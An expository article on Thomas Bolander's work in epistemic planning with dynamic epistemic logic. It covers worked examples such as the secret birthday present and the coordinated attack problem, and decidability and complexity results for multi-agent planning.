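# Thomas Bolander's work on epistemic planning and dynamic epistemic logic

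## What is epistemic planning, and how does it work?

Epistemic planning is a form of automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal. Its states, actions and goals can concern what agents know or believe, including their beliefs about one another. Thomas Bolander, a professor of logic and artificial intelligence at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen set out one version in 2011. It is based on dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), a logic of knowledge and belief that also models actions, so it can be used to compute what each agent knows after an action. According to DTU, Bolander's wider aim is to make computers and robots socially intelligent. He leads a project on attention in epistemic planning that DTU lists as running until 2029.

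### Classical planning and a secret present

In *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, Bolander (2017) builds up the whole subject from one small problem. A father has ordered a birthday present for his daughter. It is at the post office, and he wants it at home and wrapped by the next day.

A classical planning problem consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state and a set of goal states. A transition function γ gives the state γ(s, a) that results from doing action a in state s. γ(s, a) is undefined if a is impossible in s, so it is undefined for wrapping the present in a state where the father has not picked it up. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. One plan for the father is to go to the post office, pick up the present, go home and wrap it.

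Planning programs usually work from short descriptions of the actions. Each description gives an action's precondition (what must be true for it to occur) and postcondition (which facts it changes). The program generates states from these descriptions as needed and rarely writes out all the states, because there can be very many. If the father had n parcels to fetch, there would be at least 2ⁿ states, since each parcel is either at the post office or at home, although the shortest plan would grow only in proportion to n.

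Classical planning usually assumes that only one agent acts, that this agent can observe the whole state, and that every action has only one possible outcome. Researchers have long known how to relax some of these assumptions. For example, if the father does not know which of two post offices has the parcel, he can plan with a belief state, the set of all situations he considers possible, and look for a plan that works in each of them.

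Now suppose that the present is to be a surprise. The goal becomes

At(Father, Home) ∧ Has(Father, Present) ∧ Wrapped(Present) ∧ ¬K_Daughter Has(Father, Present),

where K_Daughter stands for "the daughter knows that". This last condition changes which plan is right. If the daughter is at home, wrapping the present there gives the secret away, so the father has to wrap it at the post office. Either way he ends up at home with a wrapped present. The two outcomes differ only in what the daughter knows, and a belief state, which records one agent's uncertainty about plain facts, has no place to put that difference.

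### Epistemic states, event models and the product update

DEL supplies the place. An epistemic state consists of a set W of possible worlds, a link relation Rᵢ for each agent i, and one or more designated worlds. Each world settles every plain fact. A link from w to v for agent i means that in w, agent i considers v possible. With a single designated world, that world is the actual one. The truth condition for knowledge is then:

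Kᵢp is true at w exactly when p is true at every world v such that w Rᵢ v.

Anne knows that Bob knows p if p is true at every world reached by following one of Anne's links from the actual world and then one of Bob's. The formula for this has a modal depth of 2, meaning that it nests one knowledge claim inside another. Common knowledge of p (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end) requires p to be true at every world reachable by any number of steps along anyone's links.

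The links often form equivalence relations, meaning that every world links to itself, links run in both directions, and any world reachable in two links is also reachable in one. This gives S5, the standard logic of knowledge, in which what an agent knows is true and agents know what they know and what they do not know. If a world need not link to itself, agents can have false beliefs, and the same truth condition is read as "agent i believes p".

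The decisive idea for actions came from Baltag, Moss and Solecki, who gave them the same structure as states in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (1998). Agents can therefore be unsure or wrong about what is happening, just as they can be about how things are. In one of their scenarios, a child falls asleep while two others talk. The action has two possible events, one in which the conversation takes place and one in which nothing happens. The two who talk know which event is occurring, while the sleeper considers only the second possible.

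An event model, then, is a set E of possible events, a link relation Qᵢ over them for each agent, and a precondition and postcondition for each event. The product update combines an epistemic state with an event model:

W′ = {(w, e) : w ∈ W, e ∈ E, and w satisfies the precondition of e}

(w, e) R′ᵢ (v, f) exactly when w Rᵢ v and e Qᵢ f

The new worlds are the pairs of an old world and an event that could occur in it. An agent links two pairs when it links both their worlds and their events. A pair (w, e) inherits its facts from w, except where the postcondition of e changes them, and it is designated when both w and e are. As Baltag and colleagues spell out, the rule for links assumes that an agent's uncertainty about the situation is independent of its uncertainty about the action, apart from the test of preconditions.

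The 1998 paper dealt with purely epistemic actions, which change what agents know or believe but no other facts. Planning to fetch a parcel also requires postconditions, which specify how an action changes other facts, and the 2011 framework includes them. An epistemic planning task consists of an initial epistemic state, a finite set of actions that may have postconditions, and a goal formula. The product update serves as the state-transition function γ.

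### Two private announcements

Aucher and Bolander, in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013), give an example small enough to work through by hand. Agents 0 and 1 do not know whether p is true. In fact it is. The goal is that both should believe p while neither believes that the other does:

B₀p ∧ B₁p ∧ ¬B₀B₁p ∧ ¬B₁B₀p

The initial state has two worlds: p is true in w1, the actual world, and false in w2. In either world, each agent considers both worlds possible.

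In the first action, agent 0 learns that p without agent 1 noticing. The actual event, e1, has precondition p. In the other event, e2, nothing happens, and its precondition always holds. Agent 0 links e1 only to e1. Agent 1 links e1 only to e2, because agent 1 thinks nothing is happening. Both agents link e2 only to e2.

Two worlds and two events make four pairs. The pair (w2, e1) is excluded because p is false at w2, which leaves three worlds: u1 = (w1, e1), u2 = (w1, e2) and u3 = (w2, e2). The actual world is u1. There, agent 0 considers only u1 possible, and so believes p. Agent 1 considers u2 and u3 possible, and these two worlds are related to each other as w1 and w2 were at the start.

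The second action is the same with the agents swapped. Its events are f1 (agent 1 hears that p) and f2 (nothing happens). Three worlds and two events make six pairs, but (u3, f1) is excluded because p is false at u3, which leaves five worlds.

| World | Pair | p | Agent 0 considers possible | Agent 1 considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (actual) | (u1, f1) | true | v2 | v3 |
| v2 | (u1, f2) | true | v2 | v4, v5 |
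| v3 | (u2, f1) | true | v4, v5 | v3 |
| v4 | (u2, f2) | true | v4, v5 | v4, v5 |
| v5 | (u3, f2) | false | v4, v5 | v4, v5 |

At v1, agent 0 considers only v2 possible, and p is true there, so B₀p holds. Agent 1 considers only v3 possible, where p is also true, so B₁p holds. B₀B₁p requires agent 1 to believe p at v2, but there agent 1 considers v5 possible, where p is false, so B₀B₁p fails. B₁B₀p fails similarly, because agent 0 does not believe p at v3. The two private announcements are therefore a plan for the goal. A single public announcement would not be, because everybody recognises it, it leaves only one world, and it makes p common knowledge.

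The links in this example are not equivalence relations, as S5 requires. After the first announcement, agent 1 does not consider the actual world u1 possible and so falsely believes that agent 0 has not come to believe p. No S5 state can contain a false belief. Bolander has to give up equivalence relations for the same reason once the father starts making phone calls that others do not suspect.

This freedom makes planning problems harder to solve, a difficulty another group met at about the same time. Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel, in *Planning based on dynamic epistemic logic* (2010), wanted better guards for the stealth game *Thief: The Dark Project*. A guard who believes that the thief has not noticed him could set an ambush. If he believes that the thief has noticed him but feels unseen, he could pretend not to have seen the thief and then attack. The following year, *DEL planning and some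 tractable cases* reported that the three had reached their results independently of Bolander and Andersen. The two frameworks complement each other. Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel allowed any kind of link but no change of facts, and looked for cases that need little enough computation to be practical. Bolander and Andersen allowed changes of fact, kept to S5, and asked which problems an algorithm can solve at all.

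The drawback, which Löwe and colleagues mention in a footnote, is that an agent who discovers that it was wrong may end up considering no world possible. Suppose that, in the example above, somebody now announces publicly that agent 1 believes p. Only v1 and v3 satisfy this, so the update deletes v2, the only world agent 0 considered possible. Agent 0 now has no worlds left to check, so by the truth condition it believes every formula, including contradictions. The product update cannot revise beliefs. The problem does not arise for knowledge, which *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) still singles out as the case that multi-agent planning handles well.

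### The planner's own view

Neither agent could have drawn up the plan with the two announcements, because that required knowing that p was true, and neither knew it at the start. Aucher and Bolander plan from the view of an all-knowing outside observer for ease of presentation, but a robot that has to plan for itself cannot.

Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, allow a state to have several designated worlds so that it can represent an agent's own view. In such a state for agent i, any world that i cannot tell apart from a designated world is also designated. A formula is true in the state when it is true at all the designated worlds. An action is applicable only if each designated world satisfies the precondition of at least one designated event, so the agent never relies on an action that might turn out to be impossible.

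Their example is a closed box that may be full or empty, and the agent does not know which. The initial state has two designated worlds, "full and closed" and "empty and closed", with a link between them. The action of opening the box has two designated events, one for finding it full and one for finding it empty. These events are not linked, because the agent will see what is inside. The product update gives two designated worlds, "full and open" and "empty and open", with no link between them.

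Both worlds in this result are designated because the agent, while planning, cannot tell which one will come about. They are not linked because the agent will be able to tell once it acts. Bolander and Andersen call such worlds plan-time indistinguishable. Linked worlds are run-time indistinguishable, meaning that the agent will not be able to tell them apart even after acting. So in the state after opening the box, it is already true that the agent knows whether the box is full, but not yet true that the agent knows it is full or that the agent knows it is empty.

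Suppose the goal is an empty box. The action of emptying it has one event that removes the contents if the box is full and open, and another that changes nothing if the box is empty. The agent cannot start with this action, because the world "full and closed" satisfies neither event's precondition. He can empty the box after opening it, and both worlds then become "empty and open". They agree on every formula, so bisimulation contraction, which reduces a state to the smallest one that satisfies the same formulas, merges them. (The five worlds of the announcement example would stay separate, since no two of them agree on every formula.) So the plan "open, then empty" works whether the box starts full or empty, without branching.

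A belief state is only a set of worlds, so it cannot record whether the agent can tell those worlds apart. The common remedy in automated planning is to fix in advance which worlds the agent can distinguish. Bolander gives a counterexample in which a father is looking for a present that is at the second post office. He goes to the first, finds nothing and walks home. The world is the same as at the start, with him at home and the present at the second post office, but he now knows where the present is. A division of worlds fixed in advance cannot capture this change, because it has to treat the two occasions alike.

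The extra worlds do not let the father choose his actions along the way. A fixed sequence of six actions takes him to both post offices, even if he finds the present at the first, when four actions would have been enough. Bolander therefore also defines policies, which assign an action to each state the father may be in, with the same action for any two states he cannot tell apart.

Classical planning is the special case of epistemic planning in which each state has a single world, each action has a single event, and preconditions mention only plain facts. A world is then a list of true facts, an event is a precondition with a postcondition, and the product update changes the facts. Bolander and Andersen show that this fragment is equivalent to ordinary propositional planning. With one agent but several worlds and events, the framework captures planning under partial observability and uncertain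 outcomes.

The same paper also describes epistemic planning problems as special cases of classical ones. Both statements are correct because "classical" has two senses. Here it means any system of states and transitions, possibly with infinitely many states, and the product update is one way to define the transitions. A program can therefore search outwards from the initial state and will find a plan if there is one. But it may never run out of new states, and once several agents are involved, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a plan exists.

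Because event models are so expressive, they also take a lot of work to write. Even a phone call needs separate events for each possible answer and for what bystanders suspect, and the designer must decide which events to link for each agent. Bolander and Andersen thought the most important task ahead was probably to develop more manageable languages for describing actions. Researchers have since developed several to reduce this work, according to *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*.

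### Planning for what is plausible

Requiring a plan to cover every possible outcome is often too demanding. *Don't Plan for the Unexpected* (Andersen, Bolander and Jensen, 2013) describes a woman at the top of an unlit basement stairway. If she goes down in the dark, she will probably trip. There is a light switch beside her, but the bulb may be broken, and she has no spare.

The literature on planning under uncertainty distinguishes strong plans, which guarantee the goal, from weak plans, which might reach it. A woman who wants to get down a dark staircase without tripping has no strong plan if the light bulb might be broken. Walking down in the dark is a weak plan, since she might not trip, and it is the shortest one. The sensible plan is to flick the switch, expect light, and go down, but neither definition singles it out.

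Andersen and colleagues order both worlds and events by plausibility. An agent knows what is true in all the worlds it cannot tell apart, and believes what is true in the most plausible of them. In an update, the ordering of events takes priority, and the ordering of worlds decides only between equally plausible events. For example, if a coin biased towards heads lies under a cup, the agent believes it shows heads. Lifting the cup does not itself favour either result, so the agent still expects to see heads. A *strong plausibility plan* reaches the goal in all the outcomes the agent finds most plausible. "Flick the switch, then go down" meets this condition, but "go down" alone does not, because the most plausible result of walking down in the dark is a fall.

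This approach gives agents a reasonable plan where no guaranteed one exists, and lets them rank plans that the older theory groups together as weak. It also requires less computation, because the search for a strong plausibility plan can ignore the less plausible outcomes of each action. That search never examines more of the search tree than the search for a strong plan does, provided that both expand the tree in the same order. Andersen and colleagues prove that their algorithm always terminates and finds a plan of the chosen kind whenever one exists.

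The plan is risky because it ignores some outcomes. If the bulb turns out to be broken, the second step is still to go down, now in the dark. The agent therefore has to watch what happens and plan again when she is surprised. Unlike the agent whose false belief was exposed, she can still plan, because the model keeps the less plausible worlds. If there is a spare bulb after all, she can fit it and try again, and if the spare might be faulty too, she can do the same again.

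Replanning helps only when the agent can still act after the surprise. In the basement model she can take no further action once she has left the top of the stairs, so she can recover from a surprise at the switch but not from one on the stairs. The plausibility ordering misses this difference because it ranks outcomes only by how much the agent expects them, not by how bad they would be. An unlikely disaster is therefore given no more weight than an unlikely inconvenience. The framework also covers only a single agent. Extending it to several would mean ordering what the planner expects others to believe as well as what it expects to happen, and Andersen and colleagues left that for later work.

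## Why can no algorithm solve every epistemic planning problem?

An algorithm solves the plan existence problem if it always stops and correctly reports whether some sequence of the given actions reaches the goal. In a 2011 paper, Bolander and Andersen proved that such an algorithm exists for a single agent whose knowledge obeys S5, but not for several agents. The difference comes from the number of distinct states a planner can reach.

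### One agent, finitely many states

With a single S5 agent, the possible worlds fall into groups in which every world is linked to every other. The agent therefore considers the same worlds possible in any two worlds of a group. If the two worlds also agree on the plain facts, they agree on everything, and bisimulation contraction merges them. This reduces each group to a set of combinations of facts.

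Two facts, p and q, have four possible combinations of truth values, which can form 15 non-empty sets. A planner's state may contain several of these sets, because it separates outcomes that the agent will be able to tell apart once it acts. Contraction also merges identical sets, so there are at most 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 different states. This number grows extremely fast with each further fact, but it is always finite.

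A planner can therefore search breadth-first. It tries all plans of one action, then all plans of two, and so on, contracting each new state and dropping any it has already reached. Eventually it either reaches the goal or runs out of new states, and in the second case no plan exists.

Purely epistemic actions make the single-agent problem easier still. They can only remove worlds from the agent's group, so a plan never needs more steps than the contracted initial state has worlds. In *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, Achilleos (2026) shows that this version is NP-complete, meaning roughly that checking a proposed plan is quick but finding one may not be.

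### What a second agent changes

With two agents, two worlds can agree on every fact and still differ, because one agent may know more in one world than in the other. The coordinated attack problem, a standard example from distributed computing theory, illustrates this. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020) formalise it with only two actions in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*.

Two generals, a and b, will win only if they attack together. General a has decided to attack at dawn (d), but b does not know this. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. The initial state has two worlds, the actual one, where d is true, and another where d is false, and b cannot tell them apart.

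Sending the messenger from a to b has two possible events. In one, the messenger arrives, which requires that d is true and that he starts out with a. In the other, the enemy captures him, which has no precondition. General a cannot tell which event occurred, but b can. Arrival is possible only in the world where d is true, and capture is possible in both worlds, so the product update gives three worlds. General b then sends the messenger back to confirm, with the roles swapped. In the actual world, the messenger always gets through.

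| Messages delivered | Worlds | Now true | Still false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | K_a d | K_b d |
| 1 | 3 | K_b d | K_a K_b d |
| 2 | 4 | K_a K_b d | K_b K_a K_b d |
| 3 | 5 | K_b K_a K_b d | K_a K_b K_a K_b d |

The worlds form a line whose links belong alternately to a and b, with the actual world at one end and the only world where d is false at the other. Each delivery lengthens the line by one world and adds one level of nested knowledge. But a path of links always leads from the actual world to the world where d is false, so d never becomes common knowledge.

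Contraction cannot stop the growth. After two deliveries, the same facts hold in both middle worlds: a will attack, and the enemy has captured the messenger. But b knows d in only one of them, so contraction cannot merge them.

A search that stops only when it runs out of states would run forever here, but that alone does not make the problem undecidable. There are also infinitely many even numbers, and we can tell that 7 is not one of them without listing them all. The coordinated attack problem belongs to a class that an algorithm can solve, at least for goals that do not mention common knowledge, because its preconditions and postconditions concern only plain facts. To prove undecidability, one has to show that growing states can do something no algorithm can predict.

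### A Turing machine made of possible worlds

Bolander and Andersen did this by making epistemic states behave like a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape divided into cells that each hold a symbol. A head sits on one cell, and the machine is in one of finitely many internal states. For each internal state and symbol, a transition specifies which symbol to write, whether to move the head left or right, and which internal state comes next. The machine stops if it enters its halting state. A classic result that goes back to Alan Turing is that no algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it will ever halt.

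Bolander and Andersen turn any Turing machine into an epistemic planning task that has a plan exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any such task has a plan could therefore also decide whether any Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

In their construction, each epistemic state represents the tape, with one world for each cell in use. The facts at a world record the cell's symbol, and the world for the cell under the head also records the machine's internal state. The links between worlds put the cells in order. One S5 agent could not do this, because it would link every cell to every other. With two agents, i and j, the links can alternate, with i linking the first world to the second, j linking the second to the third, and so on. One more fact at the head's world, rᵢ or rⱼ, records whose link leads to the right.

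Each transition becomes two actions, identical except that i and j are swapped, because either agent's link may lead to the right. For the transition "if in state q reading 0, write 1, move right and go to state t", the action for the case where i's link leads right has an event model with four events.

| Event | Where it can occur | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Every world except the head's and its right neighbour | Leaves the cell as it is |
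| e2 | The head's world | Writes 1 and takes the head away |
| e3 | The right neighbour, if there is one | Puts the head there, in state t |
| e4 | The head's world, if it has no right neighbour | Makes a blank cell with the head on it, in state t |

The preconditions identify the correct worlds by what agent i knows. The proposition q is true only at the head's world. At the right neighbour of that world, i considers the head's world possible and so does not know that q is false. At the other worlds without the head, i knows that q is false. If the head's world has no right neighbour, i links it only to itself, so i knows there that q is true.

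The step where the head moves past the end of the tape needs the most care. Suppose two cells are in use, holding 1 and 0, and the head is on the 0 in state q. World w1 has the symbol 1, and world w2 has 0, q and rᵢ. An edge for agent j links the two worlds. The machine has to write 1 and move right, to a cell that no world yet represents.

Event e1 can occur in w1 and leaves it unchanged. World w2 meets the preconditions of both e2 and e4, so the product update splits it into two worlds. The pair (w2, e2) holds the symbol 1 and no longer has the head. The pair (w2, e4) is the new cell, which holds a blank, the head, the internal state t and the marker rⱼ. Only agent i links e2 to e4, so the link between the two new worlds is an i-link. The line now reads 1, 1, blank, with a j-link followed by an i-link, as the tape should. The marker has changed to rⱼ because the next cell added on the right,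 if any, must be attached by a j-link.

The planning task starts from a single world, which represents a blank cell with the head on it. Its goal is ¬C¬h, where C stands for "it is common knowledge that" and h marks the halting state. This formula is true exactly when a path of links leads to a world where h is true, which means that the machine has halted. Because the machine is deterministic, at most one action is applicable at each step. The only difficulty is determining whether these actions will ever reach the goal, which no algorithm can do in general.

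This version needs two agents and a goal that mentions common knowledge. Bolander and Andersen can avoid common knowledge by adding a third agent, k, whose relation links every world on the line to every other. Then "k does not know that h is false" can replace the original goal. They left open whether planning is decidable with two agents and no common knowledge.

### Counting without changing any facts

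The Turing-machine proof relies on postconditions, since the machine has to write on its tape. But Aucher and Bolander showed in 2013 that purely epistemic planning, where agents only exchange information, is also undecidable.

They used a simpler machine, with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. It can add one to a counter, jump to another instruction, or test a counter, jumping if the counter is at zero and subtracting one if it is not. Marvin Minsky had shown in 1967 that, even for machines this simple, no algorithm can always determine whether a given machine halts.

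Aucher and Bolander store a number as the length of a chain of worlds. The actual world leads to three chains, one for each counter and one for the number of the current instruction. The simplest version has one agent and no restriction on its links. The last world of a chain has no outgoing links, so a formula can locate any world by its distance from the end. Actions lengthen or shorten the chains without changing any facts. An action that adds one has two events that can both occur in the next-to-last world, so that world splits in two, much as w2 did above. An action that subtracts one has no event that can occur in the last world, so the update removes that world.

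S5 does not allow such dead ends because its links run both ways. Aucher and Bolander therefore replace each world of a chain with a group of three and add a fact r that is true in only one of the three. Two agents' links run through the groups in a fixed pattern, which gives the chain a direction. The last world is the only one in the chain where the second agent knows that r is false. This makes the whole construction work for two S5 agents, with purely epistemic actions and no common knowledge, which answers the question left open in 2011. Achilleos has since shown that the problem stays undecidable even if no precondition nests one knowledge claim inside another.

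The 2013 paper also has the less expected result that planning can be undecidable even for a single agent. This is true in the logic K, which puts no conditions on the links, and even in S4, where what the agent knows is true and the agent knows what it knows. Single-agent planning is decidable in S5 and in K45, a logic of belief in which the agent may be wrong about the world but never about its own beliefs.

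Both decidable logics have negative introspection, meaning that an agent that does not know (or believe) something knows (or believes) that it does not. Together with positive introspection, the matching principle for what the agent does know (or believe), this makes nesting redundant for a single agent, because every formula is equivalent to one of modal depth 1. S4 lacks negative introspection, so each further layer of knowledge about one's own knowledge can add information. Planning becomes undecidable when this can continue without limit, which is possible with one agent under S4 but requires a second under S5.

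### Three actions are enough

None of these proofs limits how many actions or facts the planning task needs, so they leave open whether an algorithm could be tailored to a real robot's fixed repertoire of actions. Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber show in *Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning* (2018) that for some fixed repertoires, no such algorithm exists.

Their proof uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once. A fixed rule determines each cell's next symbol from its current symbol and those of its two neighbours. This suits DEL, since a product update also acts on all worlds at once. They take an automaton with 18 symbols that can simulate any Turing machine, and again represent each cell by a world on a line with alternating links. Five facts are enough to encode the 18 symbols, and a sixth, true at alternate worlds, shows which agent's link leads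 in which direction. A single action performs one step of the automaton and adds two worlds at each end, so the row never runs out of cells.

The goal is that a certain pattern of symbols appears somewhere in the row. If the goal may mention common knowledge, that single action is enough to make the problem undecidable, and the planner only has to determine whether repeating it will ever achieve the goal. Without common knowledge, the goal formula can describe only a stretch of the row near the actual world. Lê Cong and colleagues therefore add two actions that shift the whole row left or right, which can bring the pattern into that stretch.

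For one fixed planning domain with two S5 agents, three actions, six facts and a fixed goal, no algorithm can tell for every initial state whether a plan exists. The actions in this domain change facts, so this result does not replace the one about purely epistemic planning.

### What a planner can still do

The theorems are about whole classes of tasks. If a particular task has a plan, breadth-first search will still find one. The plan existence problem is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm that a plan exists whenever there is one, but may run forever when there isn't.

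Bolander and Andersen reply that this can be good enough in practice. A planner inside a robot would have a time limit anyway, and would give up if it had found no plan by then. They also see the undecidability result as a positive sign of how much their framework can express, since earlier proposals for planning with epistemic logic were decidable. Undecidability is not unique to DEL. Aucher and Bolander point out that a standard probabilistic approach to planning is undecidable even for one agent if plans can be any length.

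Even a decidable problem may take an algorithm far more time than anyone has, so planners for classical problems have time limits too. Limiting the length of the plan also makes the epistemic planning problem decidable. Bolander and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan of at most n steps exists is PSPACE-complete, if n itself counts towards the size of the problem. This means that an algorithm can solve it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and that it is as hard as any problem that can be solved this way. Classical planning is in the same complexity class.

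But no general rule for setting the limit works for every task. If a designer could always calculate, from a task's description, a number of steps that its shortest plan never exceeds, then a search up to that number would determine whether the task has a plan. The theorems prove that no algorithm can determine this for every task. So whatever rule the designer uses, some solvable tasks will have no plan within the limit.

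A search stopped by a time limit also cannot show that no plan exists. This hardly matters to a robot that only has to complete a task, since it can try something else or ask for help, but it matters to someone who needs to know that a plan is impossible. Suppose the father with the secret present wants to be sure that no sequence of phone calls among the relatives could give it away. He can make the leak the goal of a planning task and search for a plan, but if the search runs out of time, he still won't know whether the secret is safe.

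A proof can sometimes show that no plan exists when the search would never end. A planner looking for a way to make the attack at dawn common knowledge will try longer and longer exchanges of messages forever, but a short argument shows that the world where d is false is never eliminated. The theorems allow such arguments for particular tasks, but they imply that no algorithm can supply one for every task that lacks a plan. Such an algorithm, run alongside the breadth-first search, would decide every case.

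## Which restricted versions can be solved, and at what cost?

The undecidability proofs all use both epistemic states that can grow without limit and events that depend on what agents know. In their 2020 survey, Bolander and colleagues conclude that removing either one makes planning decidable. Doing so also excludes some useful actions, and which ones depends on the restriction.

### Conditions about facts and conditions about knowledge

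The survey classifies planning tasks by the modal depth of their preconditions and postconditions. "The messenger is with general a" mentions only a plain fact, so its depth is 0. "Anne knows that the code is 1234" has depth 1. Postconditions have a depth too, because the new value of a fact may depend on a formula. If a door opens only when Anne knows the code, trying the door has a postcondition of depth 1.

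| Preconditions | No postconditions | Postconditions of depth 0 | Postconditions of depth 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | PSPACE-complete | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Depth 1 | Open in 2020, proved undecidable in 2026 | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Depth 2 or more | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

In the easiest class, preconditions mention only plain facts and no action changes those facts. Earlier actions therefore never affect whether an event can occur in a world, so the order of the actions makes no difference. If an action's description has size k and the goal has modal depth d, doing the action more than kᵈ times (1,000 times for k = 10 and d = 3) has no further effect on whether the goal holds.

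A plan in this class is therefore just a list of how many times to do each action. In *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning*, Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber (2016) proved that an algorithm can check such a list without writing out the resulting state, which could be enormous. This makes the problem PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough.

If actions can also change plain facts, their order matters again. The coordinated attack problem belongs to this class, so there may be infinitely many states to search. Planning is still decidable, because a finite automaton can recognise all the plans. A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states.

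The proof represents each world in a later state as a history, meaning a starting world followed by the events that have occurred since. An automaton can determine which events can come next by storing only which plain facts are true now, and there are finitely many combinations of these. A second automaton reads two histories side by side and determines whether an agent links them by checking whether the agent links their starting worlds and then each pair of corresponding events.

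Standard operations on automata then handle each part of the goal formula. Intersection handles "and", complement handles "not", and a search for a linked history handles "the agent considers it possible that". The final automaton accepts exactly the sequences that reach the goal. For example, if the two generals want b to know that a knows that b knows of the attack, it accepts every alternating exchange with at least three deliveries. If the automaton accepts nothing, no plan exists; otherwise, it can supply a shortest plan.

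The limit on running time rises steeply with the modal depth of the goal. For a goal of depth d, an algorithm can solve this class in (d+1)-EXPTIME, so its running time is at most a tower of d + 1 exponentials. If the goal concerns only plain facts (d = 0), the limit is 2^p, where p is some polynomial in the size of the task. For a goal of depth 1, the limit is 2^(2^p).

The 2011 proof established that planning is undecidable once preconditions can mention knowledge and actions can change facts. Nesting knowledge more deeply in preconditions makes no further difference, because actions can store whether an agent knows something as a plain fact. Suppose an event requires that Anne knows that Bob knows p. One public action can set a new fact x, in every world, to the value of "Bob knows p" there. A second can set y to the value of "Anne knows x" in the same way. The event can then test y. Extra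 facts force the planner to carry out the steps in this order.

Purely epistemic actions cannot store anything in this way, so they need a separate proof. Charrier and colleagues refined the 2013 counter-machine construction so that preconditions had a depth of at most 2. The only case in the table still open was the one with preconditions of depth 1 and no postconditions.

Bolander and colleagues could not fill this gap, but they found that combining two decidable classes of planning tasks can produce an undecidable one. Planning is decidable if all actions have purely factual conditions, and also if all actions are public announcements. But if a task may contain both kinds of action, and the announcements may have depth 1, no algorithm can solve every case. The proof uses three steps to simulate an action whose preconditions mention knowledge. First, a factual action copies each world once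 for every possible guess about which preconditions hold there. A public announcement that the guesses are correct then deletes the copies with wrong guesses. Finally, a version of the original action uses the remaining guesses in place of its preconditions.

### The last open case

In April 2026, Achilleos proved that the remaining class is undecidable too. The proof starts from Post's Correspondence Problem, which concerns a set of blocks, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another underneath. The question is whether some sequence of blocks, with repeats allowed, gives the same string along the top as along the bottom. For example, if block A has 0 over 01 and block B has 11 over 1, then A followed by B gives 011 on both lines. No algorithm can determine for every set of blocks whether such a sequence exists.

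Achilleos turns any set of blocks into a planning task that has a plan exactly when the blocks have a match. Two chains of worlds store the top and bottom strings. In the first stage of a plan, each action adds one block by lengthening both chains. Without postconditions, no event can write a symbol on a world, so each chain ends in a small loop of worlds that between them carry both symbols. Every new world is a copy of a loop world that already has the right symbol.

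A single action then deletes the loops, which permanently ends the first stage. In the second stage, the planner removes symbols from the far ends of the chains. The action "remove 1" deletes the last world of both chains if both carry a 1. Otherwise, it leaves a permanent mark of failure. The goal is to empty both chains without such a mark. For the blocks above, the plan is to add A, add B, end the first stage, remove 1, remove 1, and remove 0.

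Preconditions of depth 1 are enough because each event only has to check the worlds directly linked to the one where it might occur. With two or more agents, the result holds in all the usual logics, including S5. The links in the chains then alternate between two agents, and extra worlds separate the symbols. With a single agent, the result again depends on negative introspection. Planning in this class is NP-complete if the logic includes it and undecidable otherwise.

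Achilleos suggests that modal depth may be the wrong measure of how hard a planning task is. The proof also depends on actions in which several events can occur in the same world, because this is how the chains grow.

### Actions that never enlarge a state

An action is separable if no two of its events can occur in the same world. Opening a box that may be full or empty is separable, since the agent cannot find it both full and empty. For such actions, the product update pairs each world with at most one event, so the state never gains worlds, however deeply the preconditions are nested.

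A puzzle about consecutive numbers illustrates this. Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one. Both know that the numbers are consecutive and range from 0 to 6, but each sees only their own. They can only announce whether they know the other's number. Anne actually has 2 and Bill has 1. The initial state has six worlds, one for each possible pair.

Anne first announces that she does not know Bill's number. This deletes the worlds where she has 0 or 6, because she would know his number in those worlds. Bill can now tell that she has 2, and announces that he knows. Only two worlds remain, the actual one and one where Anne has 4 and Bill has 5. Anne can tell them apart by her own number, so both now know each other's number. If the numbers had to lie between 0 and 2, Anne would always know Bill's number and Bill would never know hers. No announcement would delete a world, so there would be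 no plan.

Without postconditions, every useful separable action deletes at least one world or link. A plan therefore never needs more steps than the initial state has worlds and links, and planning is NP-complete. With postconditions, a plan can be much longer, but the planner only has to store one state of limited size at a time. Planning is then PSPACE-complete.

This restriction rules out secret communication. If agent 0 learns that p without agent 1 noticing, the events "agent 0 hears that p" and "nothing happens" can both occur in a world where p is true, which the restriction forbids. It therefore excludes the father's unsuspected phone calls and the generals' messenger. Some agents can still be told whether p is true if the others can see that this is happening.

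Limiting plan length also makes planning PSPACE-complete, while still allowing all these actions. States can still grow exponentially, since each action may multiply the number of worlds. But each world consists of a starting world and a list of events no longer than the plan, so an algorithm can check the worlds without storing them all at once.

### Limiting how deeply the planner reasons

In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024) restrict the planner instead of the task. The planner reasons only about formulas up to some modal depth b, and reduces each state to a smallest one that satisfies the same formulas up to that depth.

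The new contraction can shrink states far more than ordinary bisimulation contraction. A formula of depth 2 can follow at most two links from the actual world, so worlds farther away are irrelevant. For the two generals, whose worlds form a line, at most three worlds remain after any number of deliveries. Worlds one link away matter only for formulas of depth 1, and those two links away only for plain facts, so the planner can often merge some of them as well. The contraction also gives worlds standard names, so any two states that agree up to depth b become identical, and the planner can recognise a state it has already visited by a simple comparison.

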